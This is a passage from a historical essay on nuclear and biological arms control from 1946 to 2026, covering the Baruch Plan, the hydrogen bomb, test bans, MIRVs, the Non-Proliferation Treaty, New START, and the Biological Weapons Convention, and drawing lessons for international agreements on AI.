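### Why the planners rejected inspection alone

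In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, which gave the technical work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a public power company, chaired them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, did much of the drafting. They produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

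The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone couldn't work. Most of the steps toward atomic power are nearly the same as the steps toward a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators of a legal plant intended. The consultants estimated that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Questioning foreign officials and scientists about their honesty was bound to cause quarrels, and few first-rate scientists would want such a dreary job. Without good scientists, the inspectors would fall behind and wouldn't know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

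They proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments altogether. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or control the world's uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, and run the plants that made material for bombs. It would also be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives, so that it would learn of new dangers first. With a licence, countries could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually build some types of power reactor.

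Ownership by the Authority would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any mine run by a country is a violation, and inspectors don't have to trace where its ore goes, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. A monopoly on mining was feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were known in relatively few places. The Authority would still have to send geologists into every country, but it would need to see less than an agency that watched thousands of legal operations. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the consultants were trying to reduce the access that other countries needed to feel safe.

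The Acheson-Lilienthal report acknowledged that a government could always seize the Authority's plants on its own soil to build bombs. It therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seized its share, the others would have an unmistakable warning and plants of their own with which to respond. The report estimated that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one licensed power reactor into a few bombs.

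That estimate depended on "denaturing", mixing the fuel with another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for weapons. The report acknowledged that a country could reverse this with enough effort. Groves and some scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider it misguided. Without denaturing, the distinction between safe and dangerous reactors is much less useful, and the Authority would have to own more of the industry.

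Under the plan, the United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages, with the secrets of building a bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that if the talks failed after the first stage, what had been shared might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years, though they doubted that any country outside the wartime partnership could move that fast. This is one of the few times a government has estimated the harm from a failed attempt at cooperation before making it. But the report left open when the United States would stop making bombs and what would happen to those it had.

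### What Baruch and Gromyko offered

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Baruch was popular with Congress and conservatives, and he didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. The table compares their plans with the two earlier American proposals.

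| Proposal | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up | How others would detect cheating | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | New bombs at once, and free use of those it had | Work on a bomb | No method specified | None specified |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Knowledge in stages, bombs at an unspecified date | Control of its uranium and dangerous plants, in stages | International ownership, with inspection | Left open |
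| Baruch, June 1946 | Little at first, bombs at the end | Information about its resources first, then dangerous plants | International ownership of fewer activities, with inspection | Swift penalties, with no veto |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | All bombs within three months | Work on a bomb | A committee under the Security Council, with a veto | Each country's own laws |

Accounts differ on how much Baruch changed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. OSTI says he adopted it largely as his own, with one major change, on enforcement. He wanted punishment for violations to be certain, and he would not let the five permanent members of the Security Council use their veto to escape it. Zaidi and Dafoe find other changes that seem at least as important.

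One problem was the order of steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. The United States could then have stopped and kept the information, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the plan made them show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

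Baruch also handed mining and refining to private companies, under the Authority's supervision. This may have pleased American business, but it undid part of the original design. Once private companies could mine uranium legally, a mine would no longer be a warning sign in itself, and inspectors would again have to track the ore.

The public argument was mostly about the veto, which probably mattered least. As Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, and no UN vote would stop them. But Baruch had told Americans that the veto was essential and had little room to compromise.

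Gromyko's plan would have banned atomic weapons. Countries would promise not to make or use them and would destroy their stocks within three months. He asked why anyone should pile up bombs if they all agreed that atomic energy was for peaceful use, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. The question was fair, and *Pravda* asked something similar about the stages in Baruch's plan. But only the United States had bombs, and Gromyko's plan required it to destroy them before it had any reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

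Each side wanted the other to take the dangerous step first. This was another case of the commitment problem, because neither side's promise to follow was very believable.

The commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet delegate had taken no part in discussing the draft, according to the United Nations' *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so its abstention was enough to stop the plan. Gromyko kept asking for an early ban, while the majority insisted that a ban be part of a full control treaty, as Columbia Journalism School's *1946* recounts.

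The talks continued without much hope. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegate to withdraw. In August 1949, just under four years after Stimson's memorandum, the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

### What the Soviet records show

The simplest explanation for the failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any agreement that kept him from getting one. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, immediately after Hiroshima. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up a bomb of his own.

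*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Molotov then suggested adding international inspection bodies within the Security Council system to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved on 9 November.

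Holloway thinks this was Stalin's attempt to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, not the start of a compromise. Stalin needed a Soviet alternative that sounded reasonable, so in Holloway's view his attention to the wording doesn't show that he wanted an agreement. Inspectors would also have been a danger to Stalin because they could have shown the Americans where to bomb, and he disliked having foreigners in the country at all. Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice.

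This is good evidence about 1946 but weaker evidence about 1944, because the cables date from after Hiroshima and Baruch's speech, and Gromyko was looking back over four decades of the Cold War. Stalin was clearly interested in the bomb when Bohr saw Roosevelt, since he already had spies in the Manhattan Project, but the race to build it began in earnest only after the Americans had used it.

### Why Washington didn't try harder

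The Americans had their own reasons not to want a deal. The United States was sending its wartime army home, and many officials saw the bomb as the best protection for Western Europe. They also thought they had plenty of time. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he told officials in December 1945 that the Allies controlled 97% of world uranium output.

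Groves was wrong about both Soviet uranium and Soviet industry. Carl Shulman has calculated that the Soviet economy in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so Stalin could afford a bomb if he wanted one badly enough. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard had disagreed with Groves during the war, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case widely, and few people could challenge a man who was supposed to know all the secrets.

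Secrecy also kept almost everyone in the government from knowing that an offer to stop production during the talks would have meant giving up only a handful of bombs. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better information would have saved the talks. American officials who knew how fast the Soviets were moving might have tried harder for an agreement, but they might also have bombed Soviet laboratories, as several American generals wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe think an alarming and accurate report on Soviet progress would have made such an attack more likely.

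Support for the plan was also half-hearted. Historians now think that Baruch was weakly committed to international control, if at all, and he and his staff preferred no deal to one that required real concessions. By mid-1946 both the administration and Moscow were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long.

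Baruch had the authority needed for a serious attempt at cooperation. His plan offered Stalin something of value, the eventual removal of American bombs, but only after Stalin had opened his country to inspection and given up his own programme. Washington therefore learned less about Stalin from the offer than it might have.

Stalin's refusal of Baruch's terms was weak evidence that he would refuse any agreement if he would probably have rejected those terms even when open to a deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in early 1946 there was a 20% chance that Stalin was open to some agreement, and that an open-minded Stalin had a 10% chance of accepting Baruch's terms. His refusal should then have lowered the 20% to about 18%. If Washington had made an offer that an open-minded Stalin had a 60% chance of accepting, a refusal would have lowered it to about 9%. Many Americans treated the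 refusal as proof that Moscow would never agree to anything. They may have been right, but Soviet conduct elsewhere was better evidence.

### Whether another offer could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think clearer and better-informed policy in Washington would probably not have prevented it. The changes they can imagine making a difference are drastic, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, or the two countries being equal in both conventional and atomic strength, which would have made an even bargain easier to find.

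They are probably right about an agreement as ambitious as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Such an agreement would have required Stalin to let an international body own mines and factories inside the Soviet Union, and no change to Baruch's speech would have made that attractive to him. The American side would have struggled too, since the Senate would have had to approve giving up the bomb.

Bohr's approach is harder to dismiss, partly because he was asking for less. He wanted the Allies to start talking while they still needed each other. In 1944 no country had bombs to give up, and the American public did not yet know there was an atomic secret to protect. Stalin might have taken whatever information he could get and continued with his own plans, and an agreement on control would still have been unlikely. But the attempt would have risked little, because he already knew about the project,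 and a frank talk might have left him less suspicious in 1945.

Stimson's freeze falls somewhere between the two. The United States would have given up very few bombs, and the freeze required no inspectors in Soviet territory, so Stalin had less reason to fear it. But the lack of inspectors made it dangerous for Washington. American intelligence was so poor that the Soviet test of 1949 surprised most of the government, and a secret Soviet programme could easily have continued during a freeze. Washington could have limited this risk by offering a one-year freeze while negotiators worked on inspection.

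None of this gives a probability for an agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that the episode is a single case, and they list some differences that would make an agreement on AI harder and others that would make it easier. Governments ran all the atomic programmes, whereas private companies build most AI, and bomb tests and uranium are easier to monitor than AI. But they think the United States and the Soviet Union had more sharply opposed interests, and knew less about each other, than the great powers do today.

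### What the attempt cost and left behind

The negotiations did little of the damage that sceptics had feared. Both countries continued their atomic programmes throughout, so the talks gave the Soviet Union no pause in which to catch up. Two important leaks came from outside the talks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed secrets to Moscow. And in August 1945 the US government, with Groves's support, published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. The Soviet secret police translated the report and printed 30,000 copies.

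The political damage was probably larger. Each government used the talks to make the other look unreasonable, and some Americans cited the refusal as a reason for war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted Washington to give Moscow an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

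The planners' technical work outlasted the negotiations. According to a US government chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, the United States, Britain and France were still proposing the UN majority's plan as the basis for atomic control in November 1951, unless someone found a better one. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in a journal of international law, finds traces of the campaign in the more modest oversight of atomic energy that followed. When governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they left uranium and reactors under national control and relied on inspection, which the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had thought could never be enough by itself.

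## Later nuclear talks: chances missed and limits agreed

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly on the bomb, and some of Truman's advisers wanted to regain the lead by building a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far bigger explosion by fusing hydrogen. Neither country had a hydrogen bomb or knew whether one would work, so an agreement not to build one would not have required either to give up existing weapons. The United States never proposed such an agreement.

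### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. According to a commission memorandum in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed it.

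They disagreed about what to promise. Six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build the bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a "solemn pledge" and make the American promise depend on the Soviet reply. Fermi later testified that one should try to "outlaw the thing before it was born", according to Polenberg's edition of the hearing, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002).

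Their pledge needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. The committee believed that nobody could be confident in a design without exploding it, and the United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive dust. If the Soviet Union broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs. The dual-use problem that had troubled the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants hardly arose, because the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use and a test was hard to mistake for anything else.

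There is no sign that Truman considered the idea. On 31 January 1950 he met three advisers for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman gave the right answer to the question before him. But the question was too narrow, because nobody had offered Truman any choice besides racing ahead and holding back alone.

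Secrecy was part of the reason. Even George Kennan, who advised the Secretary of State on the subject, didn't know how many atomic bombs his country had. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had worked on the 1946 plan for international control and remembered how Moscow had treated it. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any plan less binding than that one would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. So Washington's most ambitious offer made it harder to offer something modest. Advocates of the bomb lobbied hard, most of their opponents rejected it outright, and nobody lobbied for a pledge.

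Another physicist, Hans Bethe, said in early 1950 that people had to discuss the hydrogen bomb at once, or the government's thinking about it would become fixed. He said this had already happened with the atomic bomb, which by then was the basis of most American war plans.

The last chance for a standstill on hydrogen bomb tests came in 1952. The State Department had appointed a panel on disarmament that included Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA (U.S. Department of State, *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament*, 1952). The panel advised the government not to go ahead with the first test, and Bush privately took the case to Acheson because he believed a standstill would be impossible once either country had tested a hydrogen bomb. But designers had found a workable method the year before, and Acheson wouldn't try to stop a programme with so much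 support. The test went ahead on 1 November 1952, and the explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

People who think the United States missed a chance can argue that the offer would have carried little risk. Herbert York, a physicist who had run an American weapons laboratory, later estimated how far the United States would have fallen behind by waiting. In his worst plausible case, it did nothing until a Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 and then took as long to develop a hydrogen bomb as it actually had. It would have tested one in April 1956, about five months after the first Soviet test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb. The United States had a much larger stock of atomic bombs, so it could have tolerated that gap. The pledge would also have allowed theoretical work, which would have shortened the gap.

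Testing may even have helped the Soviet Union. Research described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that fallout from the first American test could have shown Soviet scientists that the hydrogen fuel had to be strongly compressed. Soviet designers later denied learning this from the fallout.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded him from building it. Sakharov thought Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted an offer, or that a ban would have lasted. A ban would also have prevented less than its advocates hoped, since the United States tested a 500-kiloton bomb that used only fission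 two weeks after its first hydrogen bomb.

Sakharov's account suggests that the Soviets would very likely have refused an offer in 1949, but it is weaker evidence that they would have refused the standstill Bush wanted in 1952. Stalin died four months after the American test, and his successors were more willing to negotiate. If Truman had proposed the standstill and postponed the test, they would have inherited a proposal to ban a weapon that neither side had yet exploded.

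### The test ban, 1954 to 1963

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and foreign governments began to call for an end to testing. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that American officials were thinking about world opinion, pressure from allies and the spread of the bomb to other countries.

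Some early proposals weren't meant to succeed. In November 1954 a message sent on behalf of Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, suggested that the West could gain some propaganda value by proposing a test moratorium, with no risk that Moscow would accept it. Washington decided not to make the offer.

More serious work began in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both sides met in Geneva to decide whether anyone could police a test ban. They recommended a network of about 170 listening posts on land, which they thought could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Within months, American scientists had data from new underground tests showing that many more small explosions would look like earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had expected. Soviet negotiators at first refused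 to discuss the data, and the two sides began to dispute the scientific agreement that had made talks possible.

Meanwhile both countries had stopped testing, under an informal moratorium that nobody policed. In July 1961 Khrushchev decided to end it. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov was the only person at a Kremlin meeting who openly objected. He said new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September and carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

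This was a clear case of breakout. The Soviet Union had prepared its tests in secret while its diplomats were discussing a ban, and the United States needed until April 1962 to resume tests in the atmosphere. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reports that Kennedy then wanted inspectors to watch for preparations as well as monitors to detect explosions. The moratorium therefore made an agreement harder to reach, because Washington now wanted more access.

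Soviet leaders thought inspectors would be spies. In 1960 they offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted 20. In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three, believing that an American negotiator had told a Soviet diplomat this would be enough. The negotiator denied saying this, and Kennedy asked for eight to ten, then seven. Khrushchev, who had already persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept three, felt cheated.

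The difference of four inspections a year mattered if there were many doubtful tremors. Suppose that instruments record 100 tremors a year that could be earthquakes or explosions, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. The table shows the chance that they will catch at least one test, and how that chance changes if better instruments leave only 20 doubtful tremors.

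| Inspections a year | 100 doubtful tremors | 20 doubtful tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Soviet offer) | 14% | 60% |
| 7 (last American request) | 31% | 92% |
| 20 (American request in 1960) | 68% | 100% |

Seven inspections would have roughly doubled the odds of catching cheating, but better instruments would have helped more. The two sides also hadn't agreed how large an area inspectors could search. Even if they had settled on five inspections, the Senate might well have rejected the treaty, since many senators thought seven was too few.

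A narrower agreement broke the deadlock. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside the Soviet Union, but not underground. The Soviet Union refused, but eleven months later it accepted much the same terms, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

The Cuban missile crisis had come in between. Finke quotes Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war had been at least one in three. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The governments also agreed on a hotline that month.

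This is probably the best example of a fright that led to an agreement, although other conditions helped. Both countries had just finished large series of tests, the public was worried about fallout, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him more reason to want calm relations with Washington. The negotiators had also spent five years learning which tests they could detect, and they had a draft ready. If the crisis had come in 1957, they would have had neither that knowledge nor a draft.

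The treaty ended most fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than half of their nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground. France and China didn't sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Governments didn't complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

### Missiles with several warheads

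In August 1968 the United States first tested missiles that could each send several warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), to different targets. That same month, Washington and Moscow were about to announce talks on limiting strategic weapons, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia and President Johnson called off the announcement. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened 15 months later, when the American tests were well advanced.

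MIRVs made it more tempting to attack first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while its enemy still has 500. If each missile carries three, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Both superpowers also had missiles on submarines, so neither could have disarmed the other this way, but planners on both sides still worried about their silos.

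In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a joint halt to MIRV tests. The American and Soviet negotiators each proposed a ban that suited their own country. The Americans proposed banning testing and deployment, with on-site inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. This would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing a weapon that the United States had already tested for nearly two years. The Soviet side proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, which would have let its engineers catch up, and nobody could have checked whether factories were making MIRVs.

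The United States began to deploy missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) in June 1970. During the arms talks with the Soviet Union, an essay in The New York Review of Books described the talks as another chance to control nuclear weapons and warned that it too might be lost. The warning was half right. In 1972 the two countries strictly limited missile defences. The main official reason for building MIRVs had been that extra warheads could overwhelm such defences. But the two countries froze only the number of missile launchers, so each could keep adding warheads. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

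The American lead didn't last. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. By the end of the Cold War, the Soviets had 308 missiles of one type with ten warheads each, which American officials regarded as the greatest threat to American missile silos. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

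Verification had also become harder, because it was too late to rely on watching test flights and satellites couldn't show what was inside deployed missiles. Under the second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, if a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. This rule worked without inspectors, but it could only limit a weapon that already existed.

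A better American offer in 1970 probably would not have led to a ban on MIRVs, because the Soviet Union was behind and a halt to testing would have kept it behind. The better time was before August 1968, when neither side had tested MIRVs, but the talks hadn't started by then. Johnson could have delayed the first American tests until they did. This would have shortened a US lead of about five years by a few months.

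### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Part of the reason is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in July 1968 and which took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material.

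The main obstacle had been West Germany. In the early 1960s the United States was planning a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, and the Soviet Union refused to sign anything that might give the West Germans a share in nuclear weapons. The plan lost support within NATO, and the United States dropped it in the mid-1960s. Meanwhile, China's nuclear test had given both superpowers a new reason to worry about which country would get the bomb next.

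*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. They doubt that states will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Their theory fits the superpowers well but doesn't explain why countries without the bomb agreed not to acquire it.

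For many of those countries, the decision resembled a stag hunt. Sweden, which had worked on a bomb of its own, was safer without one as long as its neighbours had none either, and inspections gave it some assurance that they didn't. Others had an American guarantee of protection or couldn't have afforded a bomb. Finke thinks fear of nuclear war made governments accept checks they would otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. He notes that governments had never before voluntarily given an international body this much control.

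In return, the nuclear powers also promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm. They kept the first promise much better than the second, and many members without the bomb have complained about this ever since. The first treaty on strategic arms, in 1972, let both arsenals grow.

West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would steal their industrial secrets and that American competitors would escape inspection. In December 1967 Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors. The offer did little to stop the spread of the bomb, because the United States already had it, but it answered the complaint about unfair competition.

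The inspectors mainly do accounting. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and the inspectors compare its records with measurements, seals and cameras at the plants. The IAEA bases its detection targets on how quickly a country could make a bomb. It assumes that eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for one, and it aims to detect the loss of that much ready-to-use plutonium within about a month. This accounting reduces the need to judge people's intentions, but it covers only material the agency knows about.

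This weakness became clear after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq had appeared to be a member in good standing, and some of the work had gone on at sites the inspectors visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but members can choose whether to accept it.

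India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this hasn't stopped North Korea from building more bombs. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

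So the treaty didn't stop the governments that most wanted a bomb. It probably had more effect on countries that could have built one but were undecided, although nobody knows how many would have gone ahead without it. It also reached those countries before they had weapons to give up or armed forces that relied on them.

### Inspectors in the missile factories

The superpowers agreed to let the treaty's inspectors check other countries long before they let in each other's inspectors. This changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted to spend less on arms. He also had less to hide than Stalin, since American satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for 25 years.

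In 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, and each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The United States had earlier demanded the right to inspect almost any site, which was easy to do while it expected Moscow to refuse. When Moscow proved willing, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American weapons plants, and they asked for less.

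The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, followed in 1991. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. It also solved the old problem with MIRVs. Inspectors chose a missile, the hosts opened its nose and put covers over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects without seeing their design. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this let inspectors check compliance without seeing enough to threaten either side's security.

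Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in decades no treaty limits American and Russian strategic weapons. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, but Trump turned him down and did not try to negotiate a successor before the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The United States wanted a new kind of agreement that included China.

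Each government blames the other. Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva told Sputnik, the Russian state outlet, that New START had lapsed because of Washington's position (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). Putin's offer gives his claim some support, but it would have brought back only the treaty's limits, without the inspections that Russia had suspended.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement. When the six months were over, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take so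 long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin acknowledged that their declaration had no ambitious goals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). They also declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev had said this 41 years earlier. But in 1985 the US and Soviet governments were already negotiating about missiles, and they signed a treaty two years later.

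China still refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. It had about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. Equal limits would either let China build several times as many warheads as it has or require the other two to make cuts they haven't offered. American and Chinese officials held one round of arms control talks in November 2023, and China suspended further talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

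As a simpler first step, the Arms Control Association wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles. Satellites could do much to check the number of missiles and bombers. But the United States and Russia no longer have inspectors looking under each other's nose cones to count warheads, and China has never let either country inspect its missiles this way.

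## Biological and chemical weapons: the problem of checking dual-use work

Nuclear inspectors can count missiles and weigh plutonium, but inspectors looking for biological weapons have much less to count. A vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, and the tanks that grow it also make vaccines and beer. Officials once even considered restricting breweries (Lewis, 2026, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*). Governments still managed to ban biological weapons in 1972, two decades before chemical weapons, because they left inspection out of the agreement.

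### Why the ban came quickly

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the 1960s diplomats treated the two as one subject, and chemical weapons delayed agreement on both because armies had large stocks of them and some generals wanted to keep them. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons separately, but the Soviet Union objected.

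On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme had just begun to succeed after 25 years of work. In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make. The United States destroyed its whole stock over the next three years but kept its research on defences.

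Nixon wasn't giving up much by renouncing biological weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and a change of wind can carry them back to the side that released them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them if anyone attacked the country with germs. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, had also warned the government that biological weapons would be cheap once somebody had worked out how to make them, and that the United States was doing that work for countries that could never afford a nuclear bomb.

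In terms of the games described earlier, the United States preferred restraint even if the Soviet Union raced, so it had little need to be sure of Soviet compliance. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty on biological weapons. By August the two countries had submitted identical drafts, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

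Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) notes that the criterion covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet. A rule about purposes therefore doesn't become outdated the way a limit on computing power does. But it makes compliance depend on intentions, which inspectors can't see.

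The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American and British officials knew that they couldn't verify the ban but thought it was better than no ban, especially as both countries had already given up the weapons.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days.

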